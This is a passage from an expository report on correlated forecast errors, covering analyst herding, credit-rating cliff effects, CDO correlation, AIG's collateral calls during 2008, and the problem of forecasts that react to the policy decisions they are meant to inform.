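Analysts early in their careers have a reason to stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. Consistent with these incentives, inexperienced analysts deviated less from the consensus and were less likely to issue timely forecasts.

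Other studies find that analysts do the opposite of copying. If an analyst combines private and public information correctly, the forecast should move too far from the consensus, relative to actual earnings, as often as it moves too little. Chen and Jiang tested this on nearly 1.4 million quarterly forecasts issued between 1985 and 2001. On average, analysts gave too much weight to their private information. They did so most when it was favourable, and may have given it too little weight when it was unfavourable. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) used a test designed to allow for correlated information and industry-wide shocks, and similarly found that analysts "anti-herd", moving past the consensus in the direction of their private information.

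The disagreement is partly about measurement. Chen and Jiang object to measuring herding by distance from the consensus, because an analyst who knows little beyond what is public should stay close to it. Some of the caution that Hong and colleagues observed among newcomers may reflect this lack of private information. Their finding about dismissals is harder to explain this way and suggests that the pressure to conform is real. But Chen and Jiang also found that analysts weighted information more accurately early in their careers, so the pressure may mostly restrain exaggeration. Clements (2017), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, adds that the usual tests can falsely indicate herding when forecasters disagree for other reasons.

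Some studies do find evidence of copying, however. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* used brokerage mergers, which change how many analysts cover a company, and found that analysts have a strategic incentive to herd. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found strong herding among analysts who had just changed employer, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy. Chen and Jiang also cite an earlier finding by Welch that analysts herd in their stock recommendations, where the cascade model predicts it. Copying probably matters for some analysts and some decisions, but it is unlikely to be the main source of shared error in earnings forecasts.

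Analysts who put too much weight on their private information make their own forecasts less accurate but can make the consensus more accurate. Private errors largely cancel in an average, as in the previous section's example of overreacting forecasters, but an error in the public information remains because every forecast shares it.

Variety in how analysts work has a similar benefit. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren sorted revisions of quarterly earnings forecasts into five types by how they appeared to weigh public information. Some followed company accounts, for example, while others followed or opposed other analysts' forecasts. A wider mix of types was associated with more disagreement and a more accurate consensus. For the median company, adding a forecast of a new type was associated with a 44 percent larger gain in accuracy than adding one of a type already present.

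This is what one would expect from the effective number, but the finding is a correlation, and companies with varied forecasts may differ in other ways. The finding would also be hard to use when choosing which analysts to follow, because analysts rarely stick to one type. Among analysts covering three companies in a quarter, only 6.7 percent used the same type for all three.

### Agreement mistaken for certainty

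The spread among forecasts reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose twenty forecasters have typical errors of 10 percent, and their errors are correlated at r = 0.5. Their forecasts will typically differ from their average by about 7 percent, and that average will typically miss the true value by about 7 percent. A user who believed the errors were independent would divide the spread by the square root of 20 and expect the average to miss by only 1.6 percent. If the shared error grows, the consensus becomes less accurate but the spread doesn't change.

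Company analysts are an extreme case. *Experts' earning forecasts* found that their errors were three to ten times the spread of their forecasts, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.90 to 0.99 between one analyst's error and another's. The paper argues that only copying can explain such a gap, because analysts who judged ambiguous information for themselves would disagree about as much as they were wrong. But news that arrives after everyone has published a forecast also causes large errors without causing disagreement. In January 2020, for instance, analysts could have agreed closely about the coming year's earnings without copying, and the pandemic would still have made their forecasts wrong.

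Still, analysts' forecasts tended to be further off when they disagreed more. Across companies and years, the same paper found a correlation of 0.46 between the spread of forecasts and the size of the error. But the line fitted to these data predicts an error even when analysts agree perfectly, so wide disagreement is a better reason for caution than close agreement is for confidence.

### Fifty cheap shares

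Shared errors are especially damaging to an investor who relies on diversification. A fund might buy shares priced below 15 times their forecast earnings. If a share costs 100 and analysts expect earnings of 7, its ratio is 14.3 and the fund buys it. If analysts then cut their forecast by 30 percent, to 4.9, the ratio rises to 20.4 at the same price. A cut of only 4.8 percent would have pushed the share over the limit.

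A sensible fund knows that single forecasts are unreliable, so it buys fifty such shares in equal amounts. If each earnings forecast has a typical error of 20 percent and the errors are independent, the error for the whole portfolio is 20/√50, or about 2.8 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is

20 × √[(1 + 49 × 0.5)/50] ≈ 14.3 percent

The fund owns fifty shares, but their forecast errors are so correlated that they cancel out less than the errors of two independent shares would. If the forecasts are right on average and their errors are normally distributed, the portfolio's true ratio will exceed 15 about one time in twenty when the errors are independent, and more than one time in three when they are correlated.

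Here r measures whether the consensus for one company tends to be wrong in the same direction as the consensus for another, not the correlation between analysts who follow one company. A fund could therefore use excellent forecasts, each the average of many independent analysts, and still find that its fifty errors move together in a recession. *Experts' earning forecasts* found correlated errors among 324 large US companies between 1990 and 2003, and the strongest patterns followed industries. Errors for makers of everyday consumer goods seemed unrelated to the rest of the market, while finance was a special case. Spreading the fifty shares across industries therefore helps if whatever makes the forecasts wrong stays within one industry.

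The actual market reached the ratio in this example. On 8 May 2020, the S&P 500 stood at 20.4 times expected earnings for the next twelve months, compared with a five-year average of 16.7, according to *Earnings Insight*, a weekly report from the data company FactSet (Butters, 2020). As estimates fell, the ratio rose to 21.2 by mid-June, according to Axios. Share prices were also recovering then, so lower estimates explain only part of the rise.

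### Earnings forecasts in 2008–09 and 2020

In November 2008, analysts expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to fall by 17 percent that year and then grow by 30 percent in 2009. Financial Planning's *As Analysts Lower Earnings Forecasts, Downward Trend May Portend Future* (2009) reports that profits fell by 40 percent in 2008, and that analysts cut their 2009 growth forecast to 24 percent, then 20, then 9. The growth rates understate the change because the 2008 profits they start from were also lower than expected. If profits in 2007 were 100, the November forecast for 2009 was 83 × 1.30, or about 108, and the later one was 60 × 1.09, or about 65, which is 39 percent lower.

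In 2020 analysts revised their estimates faster. At the end of March they expected S&P 500 companies to earn $36.93 per index share in the second quarter. Butters reports that the estimate had fallen to $23.69 by the end of May and $23.25 by the end of June, a total cut of 37 percent in three months. The average cut during a quarter over the previous fifteen years was 4.6 percent. The 2020 cut was the largest since FactSet began tracking them in 2002, exceeding the previous record of 34.3 percent from the last quarter of 2008.

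According to FactSet's *Record High Cuts to S&P 500 EPS Estimates for CY 2020* (2020), five of the S&P 500's eleven sectors, including energy, health care and real estate, had larger cuts to their full-year earnings estimates in the first half of 2020 than in any other first half since 1996. Owning shares in several industries therefore gave limited protection against the error.

Prices moved well before the forecasts caught up. The S&P 500 lost 20 percent between the end of December and the end of March. It then gained 20 percent over the next three months, while analysts made their record cut to second-quarter earnings estimates. A fund that waited for the new estimates before selling would have held through the fall and sold during the recovery.

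### A fault or a correct response to news

Analysts who all cut their forecasts after the same event may each be doing their job properly. No one could be expected to include a pandemic in a forecast made in autumn 2019, and once it began, any competent analyst had to lower expected earnings for most companies. If they had spread their cuts over a year to avoid moving together, they would have kept publishing figures they knew were too high.

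Forecasters who revise together are at fault to the extent that the information behind the revision was available earlier. Both episodes contain some evidence of delay. FactSet reports that earnings in the first quarter of 2020 fell by 15.0 percent from a year earlier, while on the day the quarter ended analysts still expected a fall of only 6.9 percent. The successive cuts to the 2009 growth forecast fit the pattern that underreaction produces. But a single run of cuts proves little, because bad news kept arriving through that winter and the cuts may have been responses to it.

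Analysts may also have cut their estimates too far in 2020. International Business Times (2020) reports that about 83 percent of S&P 500 companies beat their second-quarter estimates, and quotes an investment professional who thought that analysts had overdone the cuts. This is weak evidence, because many companies beat their estimates in ordinary quarters too. Stronger evidence comes from FactSet, which found that analysts raised their third-quarter estimate in July, when they would normally have cut it further, after cutting it by 23.6 percent between April and June. Most of the 2020 revision looks like a correct response to news that all analysts received, with a delay at the beginning and possibly some overshooting at the end. The 2008–09 revision looks more like a lag, although there are too few figures to tell whether analysts were slow or the recession was getting worse.

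Users can also mistake the number of revisions for evidence. If twenty analysts cut their forecasts after reading the same announcement, an investor who has read it too learns little from the twentieth cut that the first didn't already show. An investor who counted each cut as fresh bad news would react many times to one event.

A fund that must sell any share above 15 times forecast earnings has to sell when a forecast cut pushes a share over that limit, whether analysts were slow or merely surprised. If they were slow, a faster source, such as the share price, might have warned the fund earlier. If the news was new to everyone, better forecasters would not have helped, and the fund's losses depend on how much its rule forces it to sell at once.

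## Rules with a cut-off and the case of credit ratings

Under a threshold rule, a small change in an estimate can force a large action if it crosses the cut-off. This is called the cliff effect. A much larger change that doesn't cross the cut-off has no effect.

A cut-off based on credit ratings can force a large sale after a small change in risk. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to the C grades, with plus and minus signs marking smaller steps called notches. Moody's uses a similar scale. Ratings of BBB− and above count as "investment grade", and many funds are not allowed to buy anything lower. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, cite Fitch's estimates that 7.3 percent of corporate bonds rated BBB− default within ten years, compared with 10.2 percent of those rated BB+, one notch lower. If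 investors recover half their money after a default, a downgrade from BBB− to BB+ lowers the expected repayment by about 1.5 percent of the amount owed, yet a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds must sell its whole holding.

### Why ratings change late

Agencies say that they rank borrowers by risk and do not predict how many will default. Kiff points out in *Sovereign credit ratings* that users often ignore this. Basel II, an international standard for bank capital, matched a rating of AAA or AA with a 0.10 percent chance of default within three years and BBB with 1.00 percent. A recession that makes every borrower riskier can leave the ranking unchanged while raising the chance of default at each rating.

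The agencies also try to rate "through the cycle", which means ignoring changes in risk that they expect to pass. Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, studied how this affected S&P's corporate ratings from 1981 to 2001. They built statistical ratings from company accounts and share prices, then looked for the rule that made them move most like S&P's. Under that rule, a rating changed only when the company's credit quality was at least 1.8 notches away from it, and the change closed 70 percent of the gap for a downgrade and 60 percent for an upgrade.

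S&P changed 5.6 percent of its ratings in an average quarter. Without the waiting and the partial adjustment, it would have changed about 27 percent, or about 40 percent if the ratings had also responded to short-term risk. This stability came with a lag of about half a year for downgrades and three-quarters of a year for upgrades. In the two years after a downgrade, ratings fell by a further 0.3 notches on average. Such predictable revisions are the same sign of lag described earlier for economic forecasts.

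Waiting for a large gap can also turn gradual decline into a joint revision. Suppose a hundred companies have accurate ratings, and a recession lowers the credit quality of each by 1.5 notches. No rating changes, because the gap is still below the 1.8-notch limit. If each company then slips another 0.4 notches, all pass the limit and the agency cuts all hundred ratings by about 1.3 notches. Real companies start from different points, which spreads out the cuts. Still, Kiff describes the same mechanism in government debt, where smoothing can "bottle up" downgrades. Between the start of 2007 and June 2010, six countries with investment-grade ratings lost three or more notches within twelve months. Moody's cut Greece by six. *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, by Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, likewise found that such ratings are more stable at first but prone to cliff effects, and that they predict defaults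 less well.

Agencies have reasons to accept the lag. A downgrade that they soon reverse damages their reputation, even if the company's condition did change twice. Investors also dislike trading in response to every fluctuation, especially when their mandates force them to. The triggers are one reason ratings lag, and the lag makes the triggers more dangerous. In 2002, Moody's considered changing its ratings faster but dropped the idea after consulting investors, companies and financial authorities, who said they valued stability. But a survey of financial professionals from about the same time found that investors thought ratings were too slow.

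Both groups may have been right about their own needs. Altman and Rijken scored ratings on how well they separated companies that later defaulted from those that survived, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. Over one year, agency ratings scored about 6 points lower than a statistical model that counted both short-term and long-term risk. Over six years, they scored about 1 point higher. A pension fund that holds bonds long-term therefore loses little accuracy by using agency ratings, but a lender who wants to know whether a company will survive the next year loses more.

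### How ratings became triggers

*What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) reports that US regulators increasingly wrote ratings into their rules from the mid-1970s. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010), these rules required banks, insurers and securities dealers to hold more capital against lower-rated assets, limited what pension funds could buy, and allowed money market funds to hold only highly rated securities. Central banks used ratings to decide which assets to accept as collateral. Private contracts also included rating triggers. Some company loans raise the interest rate when the borrower's rating falls, and some derivatives contracts require a downgraded party to hand over collateral.

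Partnoy argues that these rules turned ratings into "regulatory licenses", which are valuable because they give borrowers access to investors, even if they contain little information. The older view is that agencies prosper because investors trust their judgement. The difference matters because an investor who needs a licence has little reason to check whether the rating is right. Before 2007, complex mortgage securities paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating. An insurer that had to hold highly rated assets could earn more by buying the mortgage securities, and its regulator would treat them as being as safe as the bonds.

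### How correlation ruins a top rating

Those securities came from structured finance, which pools loans or bonds and divides the income into tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are exhausted. Coval and colleagues start with two bonds that each pay $1 or, with a probability of 10 percent, nothing. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If p is each bond's chance of default and ρ the correlation between their defaults, then

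chance that both default = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the probability that both bonds default is 1 percent if the defaults are independent, 2.8 percent if ρ is 0.2 and 4.6 percent if ρ is 0.4. If ρ is 1, it is 10 percent, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond. An analyst who estimated each bond's default risk correctly could still badly misjudge the senior tranche's risk by getting ρ wrong.

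An agency needs to know this correlation to rate a pool, though not to rate a single company, and repackaging makes the rating even more sensitive to it. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool divided into tranches in this way, and a CDO-squared is a CDO made from tranches of other CDOs. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years. They set the correlation within each pool at 20 percent and assumed that different pools were independent. The middle tranche of each pool covered losses between 6 and 12 percent and earned a rating of BBB−. When they combined the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it at the same points, its middle tranche earned a rating of AAA.

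The table shows how the ratings change when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Senior tranche of an original pool | Middle tranche of the CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Original: correlation 20%, default risk 5% | AAA | AAA |
| Correlation 40% | A range | B range |
| Correlation 60% | BBB range | C |
| Default risk 7.5% | AAA | BBB− |
| Default risk 10% | A range | Below the rating scale |

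Subprime lending (lending to borrowers with weak credit) had grown so recently that there was little history from which to estimate the correlation, so even an error as large as a doubling was plausible. A smaller error, in which default risk is 7.5 percent instead of 5, would lower the repackaged tranche from the top grade to the lowest investment grade, but the underlying bonds by only two notches.

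A rating can also fall several grades when the security's value barely changes. Raising the default risk from 5 to 10 percent lowers the expected payment on an original senior tranche by only 0.01 percent, yet the tranche drops from AAA to the A range. This happens because the top grades are separated by very small differences in default risk. A rule tied to those grades would therefore force the security's owner to act over a negligible expected loss. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared, however, loses a quarter of its expected payment when the correlation rises to 60 percent.

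### From house prices to mass downgrades

The real products resembled the CDO-squared. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that securities firms argued, and rating agencies agreed, that pooling many BBB-rated mortgage securities would diversify the risk. The agencies believed that if one security failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

The pools were much less diverse than they looked. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007, which held an average of about 150 securities each. About 89 percent of the holdings depended on housing, and roughly three-quarters dated from 2005 and 2006, so a national fall in house prices would hit most of them together. The agencies' methods were similar too, since Fitch, Moody's and S&P all offered rating software based on versions of the same statistical model. More than 80 percent of structured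 tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, but a second opinion from a similar model adds little independent information. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

Incentives made the error worse, because the firms selling the securities paid for the ratings and could shop around for the best one. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if sellers had chosen the most generous agency. But most tranches had several ratings, so shopping can explain only part of the failure.

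Missed mortgage payments began to rise in late 2006. deHaan (2016) reports in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* that senior managers at the agencies knew by early 2007 at the latest that they needed to lower their mortgage ratings. The mass downgrades began that July, so at least some of the delay came after the agencies had the information.

Benmelech and Dlugosz count 986 downgrades of structured securities by Moody's in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. Some tranches were downgraded more than once, so the number of tranches downgraded in 2007 and 2008 was lower, at 36,346. Nearly a third of these had been rated AAA. The average downgrade grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008. The share of the market affected is unclear because the paper gives two very different totals for the number of tranches at the start of 2008. The downgrades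 that year affected about 26 percent of tranches by one count and 7 percent by the other.

In an earlier wave of downgrades, in 2002, Moody's lowered the ratings of 30 percent of corporate bonds, but by only 1.8 notches on average. The mortgage downgrades stood out for their size and for how many of the securities had started with the top rating. deHaan cites a US Senate investigation that found that 90 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 had been downgraded within two years, and 80 percent had fallen below investment grade. Historically, far fewer than 1 percent of AAA securities had fallen that far.

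### Forced sales and capital charges

A downgrade can force a bank to sell securities even if it has no investment mandate that requires it to. Suppose a rule requires 2 of capital for every 100 of AAA securities and 10 for every 100 rated BBB. A bank with 40 of capital can hold 2,000 of AAA securities. If an agency cuts them all to BBB, the bank needs 200 of capital, so it must raise another 160 or sell 1,600 of the securities. Selling below the original price uses up capital and forces the bank to sell more. When many banks face the same rule, they need new capital and buyers at the same time.

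The Senate investigation concluded that the mass downgrades were the most immediate trigger of the crisis. But forced sales can't account for all of the fall in prices. An index of twenty subprime mortgage securities, originally rated BBB, fell from a high of 98 to about 5 by August 2008. Borrowers were defaulting, and investors could see that these securities would lose money regardless of who was selling. Financial institutions eventually wrote off about $520 billion, of which Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute $218 billion to CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets. Those figures don't separate losses on the mortgages themselves from losses on sales at depressed prices.

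### AIG's collateral calls

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, connected the mortgage ratings to a second set of triggers. It had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds, on $78 billion of CDOs backed by mortgages and other loans. As those CDOs lost value, the banks that had bought the swaps could demand collateral from AIG.

How much collateral the banks could demand depended partly on AIG's own rating (McDonald and Paulson, 2015, *AIG in Hindsight*). Goldman Sachs could ask for collateral only after the insured securities fell 4 percent in value, as long as AIG's swap business kept a rating in the AA category. Société Générale had to wait for a fall of 8 percent, and that threshold fell if the ratings of AIG or the insured securities dropped. Losses below these thresholds were in effect unsecured loans from the banks to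 AIG, and a downgrade could make them due immediately.

By Friday 12 September 2008, banks had demanded $23.4 billion on these swaps, and AIG had handed over $18.9 billion. On Monday 15 September, all three agencies cut AIG's rating below AA−. The demands rose by $8.6 billion to $32.0 billion, and AIG's shortfall grew from $4.5 billion to $12.4 billion. The Federal Reserve rescued the company the next day with an $85 billion loan.

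This is an error chain as defined in the first section. The agencies lowered their estimates of the mortgage securities, then lowered their estimate of AIG because of its losses on those securities. The second correction forced AIG to find cash it didn't have, which shows that a downgrade can help cause the failure it is meant to predict.

The triggers probably didn't cause the whole jump in demands. Société Générale's demands rose by $5.5 billion, but 8 percent of the $18.6 billion it had insured is only about $1.5 billion. Lower valuations or other contract terms must explain the rest. ProPublica reports that AIG had to raise $14.5 billion in extra collateral because of the downgrade, which is more than McDonald and Paulson's total. Their total covers only the swaps on CDOs, which may account for some of the difference.

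AIG also had a problem that did not depend on rating triggers. It had lent out securities belonging to its life insurance companies, taken cash as a deposit and invested much of that cash in mortgage-related assets. The borrowers could soon return the securities and ask for their money back, and they withdrew $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. AIG lost at least $21 billion on this business and more than $30 billion on the swaps. Because AIG was short of collateral before the downgrade, it might well have needed rescuing even without the triggers, but they left it almost no time to raise money elsewhere.

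Days later, critics who had accused the agencies of moving too slowly were accusing them of moving too fast. Claims Journal quoted an adviser who said they had missed the problems at AIG and were now playing "catch up". By then, either choice would have caused harm, because leaving the rating alone would have misled people deciding whether to lend to AIG, and lowering it would have activated the contracts.

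### Corporate ratings held up

deHaan tested whether credit ratings had also failed outside structured finance. The study compared the ratings of non-financial companies before the crisis (2004 to June 2007), during it (July 2007 to June 2009) and afterwards (to 2013). The agencies became better at ranking companies by their risk of default. Other measures of accuracy, stability and timeliness improved or stayed about the same, with almost no evidence of a decline.

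Lag alone therefore can't explain why the mortgage ratings collapsed. The agencies had long rated companies through the cycle too, but those ratings didn't rest on one assumption about how thousands of mortgages would behave together. The evidence excludes financial companies, so it doesn't show that the agencies rated AIG accurately.

Lenders became warier of corporate ratings after the financial crisis. Loan interest rates followed the ratings less closely, and fewer loan contracts adjusted the rate when a rating changed. deHaan attributes this to the damage that mortgage ratings did to the agencies' reputation. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang had blamed the 2010 reforms, arguing that the reforms made agencies too cautious and led to more false warnings. deHaan's wider set of tests makes that explanation less convincing, though neither study can observe why lenders changed their minds.

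### Crowding just above a boundary

When falling below a cut-off is costly, borrowers have a reason to stay just above it. Mainelli (2026), in *Sawtooth/Sharktooth Ratings*, argues that companies negotiate with agencies for the better of two nearby grades, so many end up near the bottom of the grade they receive. A small shock can then push unusually many of them into a lower grade together.

If fifty companies' scores are spread evenly across a grade ten points wide, a two-point fall in every score moves ten of them into the grade below. If half of the companies are in the lowest two points, the same fall moves twenty-five. Mainelli illustrates the argument with a simulation of 1,100 companies. The simulation assumes that negotiation causes this crowding, so it shows the effects of crowding but isn't evidence that real ratings are crowded.

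S&P often states the level of debt, relative to earnings or cash flow, that could lead it to downgrade a company. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, collected these limits from more than 20,000 reports published between 2008 and 2020. The actual ratios in companies' accounts showed a clear break at their own limits, but none at artificial limits based on averages for their industry and rating. This suggests that companies were trying to stay within their limits.

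They seem to do so partly by improving their finances. Companies with tighter limits later borrowed less and earned higher profit margins, so the limits can make companies safer as well as bunch them together. Crossing a limit doesn't automatically lead to a downgrade. S&P cut the rating or issued a more negative outlook within a year in 32 percent of such cases, compared with 18 percent for companies overall.

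A recession could still push many companies past their limits at the same time. If a company may owe at most 4 times its annual earnings and owes 3.9 times, a 5 percent fall in earnings raises the ratio to 4.1. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether this produces waves of downgrades, so it is plausible but unproven that crowding leads to joint revisions.

### Did the reforms reduce reliance on ratings?

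In its 2010 principles, the Financial Stability Board called on authorities to remove or replace ratings in laws and regulations wherever possible. It also wanted banks and investors to build up their own ability to judge risk. The instruction mentioned in the first section, for US agencies to remove references to ratings, came from the Dodd-Frank Act of the same year.

Partnoy argued in 2017 that the American reform had failed. Many regulations still referred to ratings, and the institutions they governed still followed ratings mechanically. Kiff also reported that progress was slow because ratings appeared in so many rules and replacements were hard to find. The law mainly targeted the government's own rules. Private contracts could go on using ratings, and bond funds used them more than ever.

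More recent evidence suggests that downgrades may do less damage than before. Kladakis and Skouralis (2025), in *Sovereign credit rating downgrades and Growth-at-Risk*, studied economic growth after an agency downgrades a country's government debt. Average growth over the next year was 1.11 percentage points lower. The fifth percentile of growth, the level a country should fall below only one time in twenty, dropped by 2.95 points. The effect was smaller where post-crisis reforms were in place.

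Both accounts can be right, because Partnoy looked at whether institutions still used ratings, while Kladakis and Skouralis looked at what followed a downgrade. The reforms also tightened oversight of the agencies and required them to explain their methods. Any of these changes could have softened the effect of a downgrade, so the result isn't strong evidence that investors rely less on ratings. The result also concerns government debt and may not apply to mortgage securities or company bonds. Reliance on ratings has clearly persisted, and the evidence that its consequences have become milder is promising but limited.

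### What can replace a rating?

No single measure has replaced ratings. One alternative is a statistical estimate of default risk, calculated from company accounts and market prices. Bloomberg publishes such estimates for more than 87,000 listed and 433,000 private companies, according to Mainelli. They respond faster than ratings but also change much more often. In Altman and Rijken's data, the version with a one-year horizon changed about seven times as often as S&P's ratings. Around a downgrade, it tended to show too large a fall in credit quality and then partly reverse it. A fund that sold whenever such a measure crossed a cut-off would sometimes sell when prices were lowest and have to buy back later at a higher price.

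Mainelli would prefer agencies to publish numerical scores, which would remove the jumps between letter grades. But if every fund had to sell bonds that scored below 50, companies would have the same reason to cluster just above 50. The cut-off comes from the rule that uses the score, so removing it requires a more gradual response, such as selling in stages.

Agencies could also base ratings on how a borrower would cope with a severe crisis. Such ratings would already account for many bad events, so they should need fewer sudden cuts. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher found that this goes about halfway towards reducing cliff effects, but agencies could still delay changes at their discretion.

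Between rating decisions, investors can check a company's debt for themselves against the limits S&P publishes. These limits became common only after the crisis, appearing in 9 percent of reports in 2007 and 70 percent in 2012. But they also create new cut-offs for companies to avoid crossing and for investors to watch. Bond and share prices tend to fall when S&P announces a tight limit, before the company has crossed it.

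Investors can combine measures. Altman and Rijken averaged agency ratings with statistical ones and predicted defaults better than they could with either kind alone, because the statistical ratings were more up to date and the agencies had information that the model lacked. An investor who uses both still has to decide what to do when the model shows a high risk of default and the agency hasn't changed its rating.

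## When the estimate reacts to the decision

When the rating agencies downgraded AIG, they made it less likely to survive, so they were estimating something that their own estimate had changed.

An estimate can be related to a decision in three ways. It may describe something the decision can't affect. A farmer who uses a rainfall forecast to decide whether to irrigate doesn't change the rain. The estimate may also change the outcome through the decision it leads to. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Or the people making the estimate may already have taken the decision they expect into account. Economists who expect the central bank to fight inflation forecast less of it than they would if they expected the bank to do nothing.

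More forecasters or faster updating would make the rainfall forecast more useful but may not help the bank or the central bank. Even a perfectly accurate estimate can lead to a bad result, or contain nothing the user needs, if it reacts to the decision.

### A central bank that follows the forecasters

Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2 percent and believes that private forecasters know more than it does. It could raise interest rates whenever they forecast more than 2 percent and cut them whenever they forecast less. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed why this can fail. A simplified version of the argument has four premises:

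1. Forecasters know something about the pressure on prices that the bank doesn't.
2. They forecast the inflation they actually expect, including the effect of the bank's response.
3. The bank learns about the pressure only from their forecasts.
4. The bank adjusts its interest rate until the forecast is exactly 2 percent.

Suppose inflation would reach 5 percent if the bank did nothing. Forecasters know that the bank will respond until they forecast 2 percent, so they forecast 2 percent. They would also forecast 2 percent if inflation were heading for 1 percent. The bank therefore sees the same forecast and sets the same interest rate in both cases. But inflation would then differ by 4 points between the two cases. Forecasters who know where inflation is heading without a response could not expect 2 percent in both, so the four premises cannot all be true.

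Bernanke and Woodford reached this conclusion in a fuller model, in which prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand. They found that strictly targeting private forecasts was typically inconsistent with a rational-expectations equilibrium, in which people's expectations fit the outcomes their own behaviour produces.

A bank that responds less strictly avoids the contradiction but gets a weaker signal. Let s be the number of points by which inflation would exceed 2 percent without a response, and suppose each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by one point. If the bank raises the rate by φ points for every point of forecast inflation above 2 percent, the forecast exceeds 2 percent by

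f = s − φf, so f = s/(1 + φ)

With s = 3, the excess is 1.5 points when φ is 1, 0.3 when φ is 9 and 0.03 when φ is 99. The bank can still infer the pressure from the forecast, but when φ is large, small misreadings cause large errors in the interest rate. If the bank misreads the forecast by 0.1 points, it sets the rate wrong by 0.9 points when φ is 9 and by 9.9 when φ is 99.

Actual misreadings can be larger than that. Central banks often infer investors' inflation forecasts from the gap in yield between ordinary government bonds and bonds that compensate for inflation. Part of this gap is a reward for bearing inflation risk. In his 2004 speech *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*, Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, cited estimates of this reward ranging from 0.35 to 1 percentage point and noted that it changes over time.

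The contradiction disappears if any of the premises is false. Bernanke and Woodford recommend dropping the third and having the bank rely on its own explicit model of the economy. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford describes how the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand do this, making their own projections based on how they intend to set interest rates.

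Forecasters could also drop the second premise and publish the inflation they would expect if the bank did nothing, much as some AI forecasters assume no deliberate slowdown. The bank would then see 5 percent or 1 percent and could respond correctly. But nobody can check such a forecast once the bank has acted.

A similar problem arises with market prices. Suppose a regulator guarantees a bank's debts whenever the price of its bonds falls sharply. A trader who knows that the bank is in trouble has little reason to sell, because a fall would bring the guarantee and push the price back up. The regulator may then get no warning. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, found that it is sometimes best for a government to commit to limiting its reliance on market prices, so that prices continue to reflect what traders know.

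Private forecasts can still be useful to a central bank that has other information. Bernanke said that trying to meet the market's expectations of policy "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors", but he watched those expectations to check whether investors had understood and believed the Federal Reserve.

### Why people lean on a public estimate

Investors anticipate one another as well as the central bank. In the model of Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, everyone sees the same public estimate and also has a private one. Each person chooses a number, trying to be close both to the true value and to the numbers that others choose. Let w be the weight on matching the others, and let A and B be the precision of the public and private estimates, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. In equilibrium, each person gives the public estimate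 a weight of

A / (A + (1 − w)B)

If people care only about the truth, w is 0 and equally precise estimates get 50 percent each. With w = 0.8, the public estimate gets 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83 percent.

Suppose the public estimate is 10 and yours is 20. Your best guess of both the truth and the average private estimate is 15, so you expect other people's guesses to average 12.5, halfway between 10 and 15. You expect them to think that others' guesses average 11.25, and so on towards 10. The more you care about matching the others, the more these further steps matter. With w = 0.8 you choose 11.7, which is the best response to what the others are doing even though you believe the truth is 15.

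An error of 6 in the public estimate therefore moves everyone's choice by 5 instead of 3. Likewise, if a public forecast is revised down by 30 points while private estimates stay the same, people's choices fall by 25 points instead of 15. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found more generally that a wish to act alike makes people more sensitive to public information and the economy as a whole more volatile. In Morris and Shin's model, people who would rather act differently from one another, as competitors sometimes do, rely too much on private information instead.

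Morris and Shin also showed that making a public estimate more precise can leave people further from the truth on average. Many readers took this as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title, replied that the harmful case needs unusual parameters. More precision does harm only if

A/B < (2w − 1)(1 − w)

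The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/8, at w = 0.75, and is 0.12 at w = 0.8. For the inequality to hold, the variance of the public error would have to be more than eight times that of the private error. Svensson thinks this is very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster.

The worked case supports both papers. In it, private estimates alone have an expected squared error of 1. Adding an equally precise public estimate would reduce the error to 0.50 if people weighted both equally, but they overweight the public one, so the error falls only to 0.72. They lose much of the benefit but are still better off than with no public estimate. If the public estimate were only 12% as precise as the private ones, the error would rise to 1.56, and people would be better off without it.

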